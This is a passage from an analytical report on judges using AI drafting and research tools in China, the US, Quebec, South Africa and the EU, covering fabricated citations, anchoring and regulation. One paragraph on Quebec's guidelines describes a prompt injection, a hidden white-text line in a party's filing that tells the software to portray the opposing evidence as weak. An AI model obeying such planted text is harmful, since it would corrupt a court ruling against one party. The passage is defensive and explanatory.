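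Such a system produces warnings even when nobody makes a mistake. If new cases resemble the old ones, about one sentence in ten falls outside the range by design, so a judge who hears 300 theft cases a year would receive some 30 warnings for good sentences. If she and her colleagues respond by moving these sentences well inside the range, next year's range will be narrower. The software will then flag sentences that used to be ordinary, and the courts will appear to have become more consistent.

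### When superiors can see the departure

The Supreme People's Court lists similar-case suggestions among the tools that help judges decide, but it puts deviation warnings under court management, along with automatic checks for irregular conduct and the control of corruption risks. AI results may also serve as a reference for supervising trials. A judge who departs from the usual sentence may therefore have to justify the decision to a superior who can see the departure on a screen but perhaps not the reason for it, such as the defendant having returned the goods.

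Chinese judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life. This gives them a strong reason to check an AI's output, but it can also make the usual result attractive, because a judge who turns out to be wrong is in a safer position if she can point to 200 colleagues who decided the same way. Sprick similarly argues that judges could rely too much on AI in politically sensitive cases and difficult value judgments, because letting it "share responsibility" is comforting, but he does not measure this risk.

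In Shenzhen the pressure probably works differently, because the draft follows the judge's own result and she has no machine verdict to reject. She can still depart from the system's list of issues or its assessment of which points are doubtful. The Hong Kong fact sheet describes real-time monitoring of trials, with warnings about potential problems, as a way to make rulings more uniform. Pressure may also come from the workload. A vice-president of one court told Liu Zhuang that judges who are good with AI might pull ahead while the others fall behind. A judge who rewrites her drafts from scratch could look slow next to colleagues who close three cases a day, even if nobody criticises her for departing from a draft.

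The small-loan judges felt free to ignore the system and to tell a researcher so, which is evidence against strong pressure to use it. But the interviews took place in the system's first five months, before the court was publishing an average of 744 cases per judge.

If the log records both the preliminary and the final decision, the court could count how often judges change the result after reading the draft. A figure close to zero would be consistent with Liu Zhuang's worry, but also with judges nearly always being right the first time. The figure would also be harder to interpret if superiors read the log, because they would see when a judge corrected her own mistake.

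## Rulings issued with invented authorities in the United States and Quebec

Judges in Shenzhen know that a model wrote the draft they are reading, but judges elsewhere may not. On 23 July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false text, after members of their staff had used AI tools. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened, and their written answers show how the text passed through their offices.

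### An intern in New Jersey and a law clerk in Mississippi

On 30 June, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix. Neals (2025) writes that a law school intern had researched the opinion with ChatGPT, without telling anyone and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations, some attributed to other courts and some to the defendants. A lawyer for CorMedix listed the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

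In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case. *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reports that the order named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants, described allegations that nobody had made and quoted terms that do not appear in the law. The order also described the effects of closing diversity offices at three state universities, which the complaint did not allege. The Magnolia Tribune reported that lawyers on both sides noticed the errors. The state asked for a correction two days after the order, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

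The judges explain the failure in almost the same words. Each normally puts every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but someone entered an early draft in the public record before any of this review. Neither judge says in his letter who entered the draft or whether he had read it. If he hadn't, the ruling went out in his name without any judge having understood it, and a better filing procedure might prevent a repeat. The problem is harder if he read the draft and noticed nothing wrong, because the next false draft may read just as well.

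Wingate at first called the errors "clerical" and refused to explain them. In his letter he says he meant that his office had failed to confirm some information, and that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because a judge who blocks a law before trial has to find that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the invented damage at three universities bears directly on that question.

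Both judges later reached the same results without the withdrawn texts. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals again declined to dismiss the shareholders' lawsuit. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (2025), Wingate, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, granted a longer-lasting injunction. This suggests that the false text did not decide either case, although a judge who has already ruled in public has some reason to stick to the result.

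### What the new checks would catch

Neals has replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and added to his review procedure. The written rule removes any doubt about what he allows, but his intern was already subject to two bans.

Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. This is a good test for invented cases, which couldn't be printed, and it lets the judge check every quotation from a case against its source. But it wouldn't have exposed the wrong parties or the missing allegations, which a clerk can find only by comparing the draft with the complaint.

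A thick stack of printed cases may also reassure a judge who hasn't read them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some people took the mere presence of links as a sign of quality.

### Two citations in a Georgia divorce

In Georgia, a trial judge's order relied on two cases that do not exist, and its text seems to have come from one of the parties. Watkins (2025) wrote the appeal ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam*. A husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only "by publication", a method meant for people who cannot be found. She had moved to Texas and asked the court to reopen the case because he had not searched for her properly. The trial court refused.

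The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have prepared the order. She had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, along with five others that do not seem to exist either. The trial judge therefore had two chances to look up the repeated cases. The appeals court suspected AI but made no finding on "who (or what)" had inserted the cases. It cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum allowed.

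The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame this presumption by showing that the cases cited in the order did not exist. If the order had cited two real but irrelevant cases, the defect would have been harder to see, and she would probably have had more trouble overcoming the presumption.

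### Judges who sign what a party wrote

American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the ruling. Long before LLMs, courts therefore had to decide whether a judge may sign reasons someone else wrote.

The leading American case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1985. A trial judge had found that Bessemer City, North Carolina, rejected Phyllis Anderson for a job because she was a woman. He announced this in a short memorandum and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and the judge's final text differed from that draft.

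The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winning party's proposed findings word for word, especially when the findings are conclusions without references to the evidence. It still held that such findings count as the court's own. An appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous, meaning it is firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. When the evidence permits two views, the judge's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous.

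This test applies only to findings of fact and does not consider what the judge understood. In the supermarket case, the evidence about the wet floor supports either side, so a judge could sign whichever draft she received without reading it, and an appeals court would still uphold her findings. The court decides questions of law afresh, so the test does not protect an invented precedent.

The Supreme Court of Canada came closer to asking about the judge's thinking in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a case about a child's brain injury at birth. Double Aspect's *What They Said* (2013) reports that 321 of the trial judgment's 368 paragraphs, or 87 percent, came directly from the plaintiffs' submissions.

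Under the Canadian test reproduced in Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013), courts presume that judges act with integrity. Copying overcomes this presumption only if it would convince a reasonable person that the judge did not "put her mind to" the case and reach her own impartial decision. According to Mondaq's *Please don't copy this reasoning*, courts consider how complex the case was, what and how much the judge copied, and what role the copied text plays in the reasons. Naming the source doesn't help the judge, because she can credit a passage without having thought about it.

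The trial judge passed this test, partly because he had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments. Yet the Supreme Court overturned much of his decision for errors of law, as Bennett Jones' *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* explains. The test is a sensible check on fairness, but a judge can pass it by putting his mind to the issues and trying to understand them, and still get them wrong.

Both tests are harder to apply to a draft by an LLM. In *Anderson*, the city could object to the proposed findings before the judge adopted them. In *Cojocaru*, anyone could compare the judgment with the plaintiffs' submissions, count the copied paragraphs and see where the judge had disagreed. When a judge privately asks ChatGPT for a draft, the parties have no chance to object to it, and nobody can later compare it with the ruling unless the judge keeps a copy of the draft.

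An invented authority supplies some of this missing evidence. A judge may have considered every word of a paragraph she copied from a brief, but she cannot have read a case that does not exist. Relying on one is strong evidence that she did not check that citation, and much weaker evidence about the rest of her ruling.

### The Quebec judgment and an annulled award

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of the Quebec Superior Court cited cases that do not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the judgment awarded more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites fake decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge or anyone else used AI to write it. If the allegation is true, the errors would have been easy to catch, because the Supreme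 Court publishes its decisions online.

A few weeks later, another judge of the same court ruled on a similar failure by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties choose instead of a court. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim by a care home operator and its association. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that his reasons relied on five invented sources: three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article. He also cited a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point.

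The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected the argument that the arbitrator's result violated Quebec's rules on limitation periods. But he set the award aside on 22 April because the invented sources were central to the reasoning and suggested that AI had been used without supervision. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) interprets his guidance on the use of AI as applying to judges too.

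The Superior Court of Québec had meanwhile been testing AI agents itself. Its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) states that 22 volunteer judges took part between December 2025 and March 2026. After the trial and the scandal, Quebec's four levels of court agreed on common guidelines, which their chief judges signed on 31 August, but did not approve a tool.

### What Quebec's judges may still use AI for

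Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, for analysing facts or weighing evidence, for choosing the result or for writing any part of the reasons. With strict precautions, they may use it for supporting tasks:

- correcting, rephrasing or translating text they have already written
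- administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning
- arranging facts they have already identified into a chronology
- summarising testimony or a document in purely descriptive terms
- finding information in a specific document that they give to the tool

The first item does not cover draft judgments, which judges should not enter into an AI tool at all. A Quebec judge may have ChatGPT polish a speech, but not a ruling she has written. Quebec is stricter on this than Colombia, whose Constitutional Court accepts AI for correcting and summarising texts. Quebec's courts are partly concerned about secrecy, since none of them has an approved, secure tool.

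The guidelines try to separate reproducing the record from assessing it. An AI may reproduce what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source, but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is clear for a chronology built from facts the judge has chosen. It is much less clear for a summary, because a summary has to leave things out. If a summary of the debt file omits the receipt on page 31, the software has in effect treated the later payment as irrelevant, even though every sentence it wrote is purely descriptive.

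Quebec's guidelines address this by requiring the judge to check everything independently against her notes, the recording or the original document. They acknowledge that this checking can cancel out the gain in efficiency.

The guidelines also mention the danger that a document from a party can contain hidden instructions to an AI, which careful reading may not reveal. For example, a lawyer could add a line in white letters on a white page telling the software to describe the other side's evidence as weak. The judge would see an ordinary PDF, but the software would process the hidden line with the rest of the text. The guidelines therefore recommend that judges check the content, origin and format of such documents before passing them to a tool.

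An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines contains perhaps the most useful advice, which is that judges should work out and record their own analysis before consulting an AI. This protects them against anchoring, and a dated note would be better evidence than the Colombian judge's testimony that he had decided before he opened ChatGPT. But the checklist is not binding, and the guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI. They also do not mention interns or law clerks, who used AI in the New Jersey and Mississippi cases.

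### Assistance with a check in South Africa

A South African judge has described a more permissive approach. In *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) decided an appeal about whether two children should stay at their expensive private school while their father continued to challenge the order keeping them there. An acting (temporary) judge had ruled for the mother. Shortly before the appeal hearing, the father's lawyers reported that the acting judge's ruling was full of faulty references.

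Wright and one colleague upheld the order because it was right on the facts, and declined to discuss AI. The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately about the references. She did not find that the acting judge had used AI, but she considered AI use the most plausible explanation for one nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*. According to Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026), the acting judge had cited the case to show that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable, one of the points the mother had to prove.

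Opperman surveyed practice in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States. She concluded that judges there may generally use AI to summarise, research, edit and support drafting, provided they verify the output and remain responsible for the judgment. AI may not make the decision or be, in her words, the "verifier of last instance". Exactly one month later, however, Quebec's courts signed guidelines against AI-written reasons. Her opinion gives the view of only one of three judges, and South Africa's judiciary is still finalising its own policy.

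Some evidence supports the warning against using AI as the final verifier. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes an earlier South African case in which a judge asked ChatGPT about citations she could not find. ChatGPT replied that they existed and named the supposed judge in one of them. Newer models with access to a legal database would probably do better, but a judge who asks an AI whether a case exists should still look up the case directly.

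Mawson also reports that a judge took an approach similar to Opperman's in August. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a man whose car the bank wanted to repossess claimed that the bank had ignored some of his payments. The judge had ChatGPT match his payment records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment and said she had examined the result and was satisfied that it was accurate. This would go against the advice in Quebec's guidelines, because it involves analysing disputed evidence and personal data. But the result is easy to check, because anyone with both documents can compare the dates and amounts line by line, and the parties know what to recheck if they disagree.

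Permission to use AI to draft reasons is harder to defend on the same ground. A judge can check the sources of an AI-written argument but may miss flaws that writing it herself would have revealed, as Liu and Li feared in Shenzhen. Quebec's ban avoids this risk but gives up all the time that a good draft might save. Opperman's condition depends on a check that the public cannot see. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that the father's lawyers uncovered the errors in *FJL v TGO* by auditing the citations, and that no court procedure would have done so.

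### From finding a case to understanding it

Courts also disagree about what should happen to a ruling that cites an invented authority. Opperman decided the school dispute again using real law and reached the same result. She contrasts this with a July 2026 judgment of the Supreme Court of India, under which a ruling is void if even an "iota" of fake material entered the decision, whether or not it affected the result.

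The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong incentive to look up every case. But it would cancel a correct and carefully reasoned ruling over one fake citation on a side issue, and it wouldn't affect a ruling in which the judge misread ten real cases. The faulty texts in Georgia and Johannesburg contain several kinds of error, some of which take much more work to find than others.

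| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* | Searching for the name |
| The case is real, but the citation leads to another one | *Tyte Security Services*, with the number of a case called *Masako* | Opening the citation |
| The quotation is not in the case | A passage attributed to *Ntlemeza* | Searching the judgment for the sentence |
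| The case does not support the point | Four real cases in Lynch's appeal brief | Reading the judgment |
| The case supports a rule that does not fit the facts | The brother's payment, below | Reading the judgment and the file, and knowing the law |

For the last row, suppose that the debtor's brother made the later payment in the debt case. The draft ruling finds the claim timely and accurately quotes a genuine appeal judgment: "A payment starts the four years again." But in that case the debtor had paid the money himself, and the court reasoned that by paying he had acknowledged the debt. A payment by his brother might not show that the debtor acknowledged the debt.

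The judge searches for the case and the sentence and finds both. To notice the problem, she has to ask why a payment restarts the period and then remember who made this one. The draft may still be right if the brother was paying on the debtor's instructions, which she can't determine from a database.

Software like the Default Assistant's quotation filter can already do much of the work in the first three rows. As courts adopt such checks, fewer rulings should contain invented cases, and more of the remaining errors will be ones that take comprehension to detect. A clean citation report could then make a judge less careful about the errors the software cannot detect.

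The public record already overrepresents errors that are easy to detect. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and April 2026, according to National Magazine. That count does not include real cases that someone misread. An opposing lawyer can expose an invented case with a quick search, and newspapers will report it, but a misread precedent goes unnoticed unless the losing side reads the case.

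## Learned Hand in California: drafts that can arrive before the judge decides

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which worked with Stanford on the Default Assistant, is also testing software that drafts rulings. In February 2026 it began a pilot with Learned Hand, a start-up that shares its name with a famous American judge. According to its founder, Shlomo Klapper, the software checks the citations in everything it drafts, so it should catch most invented cases. But even a draft with correct citations can reach a judge before she has decided the case, and critics fear that she will adopt its conclusion instead of reaching her own.

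### Six judges and seven attorneys

CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six civil judges in Los Angeles and their research attorneys use the tool to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a proposed decision that many California judges publish shortly before a hearing, so that the lawyers know what they have to argue against. The Los Angeles contract costs about \$314,000 and runs into early 2027. Riverside County's court also signed an agreement in February, for \$10,000, and gave access to seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases. They mainly use the tool for research memos, and the court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings.

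The Los Angeles contract allows judges to use the tool for much more than they do now. It has a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, including on motions to suppress evidence and requests to reopen a conviction. The court's chief executive, David Slayton, says the tool will stay in the civil division until the court's leadership is comfortable with it.

The court has described the pilot in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In March, officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, which suggests that the tool is being used on live cases. In May, a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract permits live testing. Testing on decided motions is safer for the parties and a good way to check the drafts' accuracy, but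 it cannot show whether a draft sways an undecided judge if the judge who reads it has already ruled.

### Links, flags and a borrowed style

Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge uploads the case materials, and the software organises the record, researches the law, analyses the motion, drafts a text and verifies the citations, according to the pilot's announcement on Business Wire. LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026) adds that the software flags passages where lawyers distort the truth. This could be useful when the other side has no lawyer, or has one who did not read the precedent.

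A feature called "Deep Verify" compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites, and the judge can open those sources through links. Like the quotations in the debt case, these checks help the judge find errors in the draft, but not a receipt that the draft omits.

The software can also imitate a judge's style using samples of her writing. That saves editing but removes a small warning sign. A judge reading a clerk's draft may stop at a phrase she would never use and then notice that she disagrees with the idea. She has less reason to stop when the whole draft sounds like her.

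The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May. The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. The standards are reasonable, but the public does not know how many drafts proposed the wrong result or how many of those the judges noticed. Riverside has no set criteria yet and is asking whether the tool helps its staff.

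Since May, Clio, a large legal technology company, has bought the start-up, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*. Clio has also hired Pablo Arredondo, a co-founder of the legal AI company Casetext, to lead its work with courts. As of early October, neither the court nor the company seems to have published any pilot results. Martin (2026), writing with Daniel Ho in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues for a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where courts could test the newest models. A court with access to such an environment would not have to wait for a vendor's figures.

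### What the parties learn

Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know the tool is being tested on their cases. Their policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document. Los Angeles also requires judges to edit every draft, so a judge who follows that rule will never have to disclose the use of AI in one. Slayton says state rules require judges to consider disclosing AI use, but not to disclose it.

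Publishing tentative rulings still gives the lawyers some protection. If a draft gets a contract wrong, they can object at the hearing, before the ruling is final. They would probably object more effectively if they knew how the court had produced the draft. A lawyer who knew that software had summarised the file might look for documents the summary had left out, rather than assume that the judge had read everything and spend her ten minutes on the law.

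### How many federal judges use AI

Learned Hand's drafts go well beyond what most American judges seem to use AI for. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 answered in December 2025. Just over 60 percent of the respondents had used an AI tool in their work, and about 22 percent did so daily or weekly. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) described this as broad adoption.

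The survey defined "use" broadly, counting any of 12 named tools, including Westlaw's AI search functions, and a fifth of the judges used them only "rarely". When asked what they used AI for, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had already reported using one of the tools.

| What judges used AI for | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
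| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The fourth row represents two judges. With so few answers, sampling error alone means the true share could be as high as about 6 percent. Nearly four in five of the judges surveyed did not answer, and they may use AI less because it does not interest them, or use it more and prefer not to say so. Bankruptcy judges were more likely to answer than other judges and were frequent users, but weighting the answers by the actual number of each type of judge would leave the share of daily or weekly users at about 22 percent.

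The survey excluded state judges, such as those in Los Angeles, and Learned Hand was not among the 12 tools. Judges also had to report on their staff's use of AI, and several did not know what their clerks did with it. The New Jersey judge whose intern secretly used ChatGPT could have answered honestly but incorrectly.

### Is the software like a law clerk?

Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, accepts AI for repetitive tasks but objects to using it to generate rulings. He told the Los Angeles Times that a proposed ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot said that a draft becomes a "reference point" even for a judge who rejects it. The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, replied that clerks and research attorneys have long helped judges with research, analysis and drafting without taking over their decisions.

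Oftring's reply misses part of the objection, because Hochman made the same objection to drafts by clerks. Courts have accepted this influence for decades, and American law even lets a judge sign findings that the winning party wrote, but that doesn't make the influence harmless. Still, the reply puts some pressure on critics to explain why a draft by software is worse than one by a clerk.

One reason is that a judge can question a clerk. If she asks, "Did you read the whole file?", the clerk may admit that he stopped at page 20. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing Learned Hand, says she can ask the tool quite specific questions too. But if she asked why a draft omitted the receipt, its answer might not give the real reason. Clerks also make up reasons afterwards, though a clerk usually remembers whether he opened the page. A better request would be, "List every payment in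 the file with its page number", because the judge can check the answer against the file.

A clerk and a judge also get to know each other. After six months, the clerk knows which arguments the judge distrusts, and she knows that he is careful with dates and weak on contract law. Software can copy her style without reflecting where she would hesitate. She can learn the software's weaknesses too, but if the vendor replaces one of the underlying models, some of what she learned will be out of date, and she may not be told about the change.

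Clerks have a personal reason to check their work, since a clerk who invents a precedent may lose his job and reputation. The vendor can lose a contract, but only if someone notices the errors and counts them. In the software's favor, Klapper rightly points out that a court can test it for bias in a way it cannot test people, for example by changing the names on old files. This helps only if somebody does the testing and judges see the results.

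The biggest difference between a clerk's drafts and software's may be volume. A clerk who needs two days for a draft gives the judge two or three a week. Software could deliver 40 in a morning, and even if each were as good as the clerk's, the judge would have much less time for each one. A judge in the federal survey worried about missing "some nuance that I would have caught if I did the work myself" when editing employees' work, and expected AI to multiply that risk.

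Judges will often receive memos that combine an attorney's work with the software's. Research attorneys in both California courts have access to Learned Hand, so a judge may get a memo from someone she has trusted for years without knowing how much of it began as machine text. The attorney adds a useful check if he read the file before seeing the software's memo. If he started from that memo, the judge may take any influence it had on him for his own view.

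### What experiments on anchoring can tell a court

Psychologists have tested anchoring on judges for decades, mostly with numbers. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how much they would award a severely injured plaintiff. Some first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than \$75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion clearly had no merit, but the judges who ruled on it awarded 29 percent less on average than those who did not.

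In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), the same three researchers told some judges what the plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks. Judges are supposed to disregard such demands. The researchers tested a low demand and a high one, each against a control group of judges who saw no figure.

| Figure the judges saw | Average award without it | Average award with it | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
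| \$75,000 minimum | \$1,249,000 | \$882,000 | 31% |
| \$175,000 demand | \$1,396,000 | \$612,000 | 64% |
| \$10 million demand | \$808,000 | \$2,210,000 | 15% |

The last column is a simple way to compare the three results. If $u$ is the average award without the figure, $a$ the figure and $r$ the average award with it, then

$$\text{pull} = \frac{r-u}{a-u}.$$

A pull of 100 percent would mean that judges adopted the figure. The \$10 million demand moved awards by the largest dollar amount but had a pull of only 15 percent, perhaps because it was so extravagant. A draft will usually propose something more plausible, so its pull could be stronger. However, a few very large awards can skew these averages, and three results are too few to establish a pattern.

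Even an obviously random number can affect a sentence. In the dice experiment mentioned earlier, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), the dice always totaled three or nine. Participants who rolled a three gave a shoplifter an average of 5.3 months, and those who rolled a nine gave 7.8. Most participants were early-career lawyers, so this is weaker evidence about experienced judges.

These findings apply fairly directly to drafts that propose a sum or a sentence. They are less informative about whether a judge will allow a claim, because she can't move part of the way towards dismissing it. If a draft affects such decisions, it should do so mostly in close cases, where a small influence can change who wins. The 2005 study also included yes-or-no decisions, with mixed results. Judges who learned of a damaging conversation between a party and his lawyer, and ruled it inadmissible, still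 found for that party less often. Judges who excluded an unlawfully obtained confession were not noticeably influenced by it. But that experiment tested the effect of inadmissible evidence, and the judges did not see a proposed ruling.

A full draft also differs from a number because it gives reasons. A judge can test them, find a weak one and reject the result, which she can't do with a roll of the dice. But the reasons may also persuade her when a number alone would not, as the arguments for wrong answers did in Bansal's LSAT experiment. Some influence is welcome, since a judge who usually awards too little in damages would do better if an accurate draft led her to award more.

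The Los Angeles court could use its old motions to run the experiment suggested earlier, in which judges receive opposing drafts, if it gave the motions to judges who had not already decided them. Suppose judges grant 50 percent of motions after reading a draft that denies the motion and 65 percent after reading one that grants it. The court would need about 170 decisions with each kind of draft to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Each of the six judges would have to decide nearly 60 motions, and probably more, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar.

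### Deciding first and reading the draft first

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, described his routine to Wu in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. He uploads the court filings and has AI produce a timeline and a list of claims, which he says would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to the lawyers or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. After he decides, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling if he knows the area of law well. Jessner, a judge in the Los Angeles pilot, says she also decides before asking for a draft, which is the order Hochman would prefer.

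A judge who decides first still has to choose whether to tell the software her result.

| Working order | What she is well placed to notice | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft, then decide | A fact or precedent she would have overlooked | Anything the draft omits, and the fact that she would have decided differently |
| Decide, then request a draft for that result | Reasons in the draft that are not hers | Her own mistake, because the draft supports it |
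| Decide, then request a draft without revealing the result | Any disagreement between her and the draft | A mistake that both made |

In the debt case, a judge who starts with the file has a better chance of finding the receipt than one who starts by checking a draft. If she overlooks it anyway and tells the software to dismiss the claim, the software will probably write a convincing dismissal. If she instead asks for a draft without saying what she decided, and the software has found the receipt, the draft will favour the lender and give her a reason to reopen the file.

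In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Schlegel worries about the middle row of this table. Like Liu and Li, he warns that AI can reinforce what a judge already believes, although he thinks the same tendency suits a lawyer with a position to defend. He advises judges to start with issues where they already know the answer, so they can see where the tool struggles.

Concealing the result from the software works best when the judge and the software make different mistakes. Imagine 100 motions that each have one right answer. The judge and the software each get ten wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18 motions and share a wrong answer on one. If the judge rereads those 18 files and decides them all correctly, only one error remains. But hard files are often hard for both. If they share eight of their ten mistakes, they will disagree on only four motions,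 and eight errors will remain even if she decides those four correctly.

In the supermarket case, a disagreement with the draft shows the judge that the case is closer than she thought and gives her a full argument for the other side after she has formed her own view. It doesn't settle who is right, because either result is defensible. A judge in the federal survey similarly suggested having AI propose alternative conclusions once chambers had reached an answer.

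AI can influence the decision even in Rodriguez's order of work, because the timeline comes first. Schlegel recommends reviewing the record before using AI, because an early answer can stop a judge from thinking the case through. Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and uses the tool as an extra set of eyes. That is a reasonable safeguard if he also reads the documents behind the timeline. One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

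Deciding before reading the draft also takes time, and these courts have little to spare. Klapper recalls that when he was a clerk, cases sat on his desk for almost a year because he did not have five spare hours to read the motions. Suppose such a case takes five hours to read and two to write up. A judge who reads everything before she decides can save at most the two hours of writing. If she starts with the draft and checks only the linked passages, she might finish in one hour instead of seven. Judges with the longest backlogs therefore have the strongest reason to read the draft first, and the least time to check it for omissions.

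## European law: the right to an explanation and the duty to interpret an output correctly

A European court that bought drafting software like Learned Hand would be subject to rules that give the people in a case a right to an explanation, and to rules meant to ensure that the judge can understand the software's output. Most of these rules come from two EU regulations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024. The judge's duty to give reasons is older and follows from the European Convention on Human Rights.

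| Rule | What it requires | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation of a fully automated decision | The person affected |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements | The person affected |
| Convention, Article 6 | Reasons for the judgment | The parties |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that the user can interpret | The court and its judges |
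| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to interpret the output correctly | Whoever oversees the system |
| AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy | Staff who use AI |

### Which court software is high-risk

Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8 covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, gives possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons for classifying these systems as high-risk.

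Article 6(3) of the Act contains an exemption. The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system, can claim it if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless someone reviews it properly
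- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the file

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but it can't claim the exemption if the system profiles people. A system that produces a score like the one in *Loomis* therefore wouldn't qualify.

Software that drafts rulings has almost no chance of being exempted from the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place software that drafts judgments, or only their reasoning, in that category even if a judge reviews and signs the draft, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Drafting doesn't count as preparation, since a draft recommends a result for a particular case. The Commission rules out the exemption even for draft payment orders in cases where nobody disputes the debt.

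Software like Shenzhen's writes new reasons for a result the judge has already chosen. A provider might also argue that this only improves the judge's finished work, but the Commission has in mind software that polishes a text the judge wrote. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a Commission web page, classifies other court software as follows.

| What the software does | Classification |
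|---|---|
| Suggests precedents for the facts of a case and how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches a case-law database by keyword | Not high-risk |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Not high-risk |
| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Not high-risk |

The classification in the third row is doubtful. The Commission reasons that a chronology organises the evidence without evaluating it. But a chronology of the debt file could leave out the payment on page 31, and the provider would have no duty under Article 13 to tell the judge how often the software misses a payment. The program in the last row could have pointed her to page 31 after she had written her own reasons. It stays outside the high-risk category only as long as it doesn't suggest how to answer the questions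 it raises.

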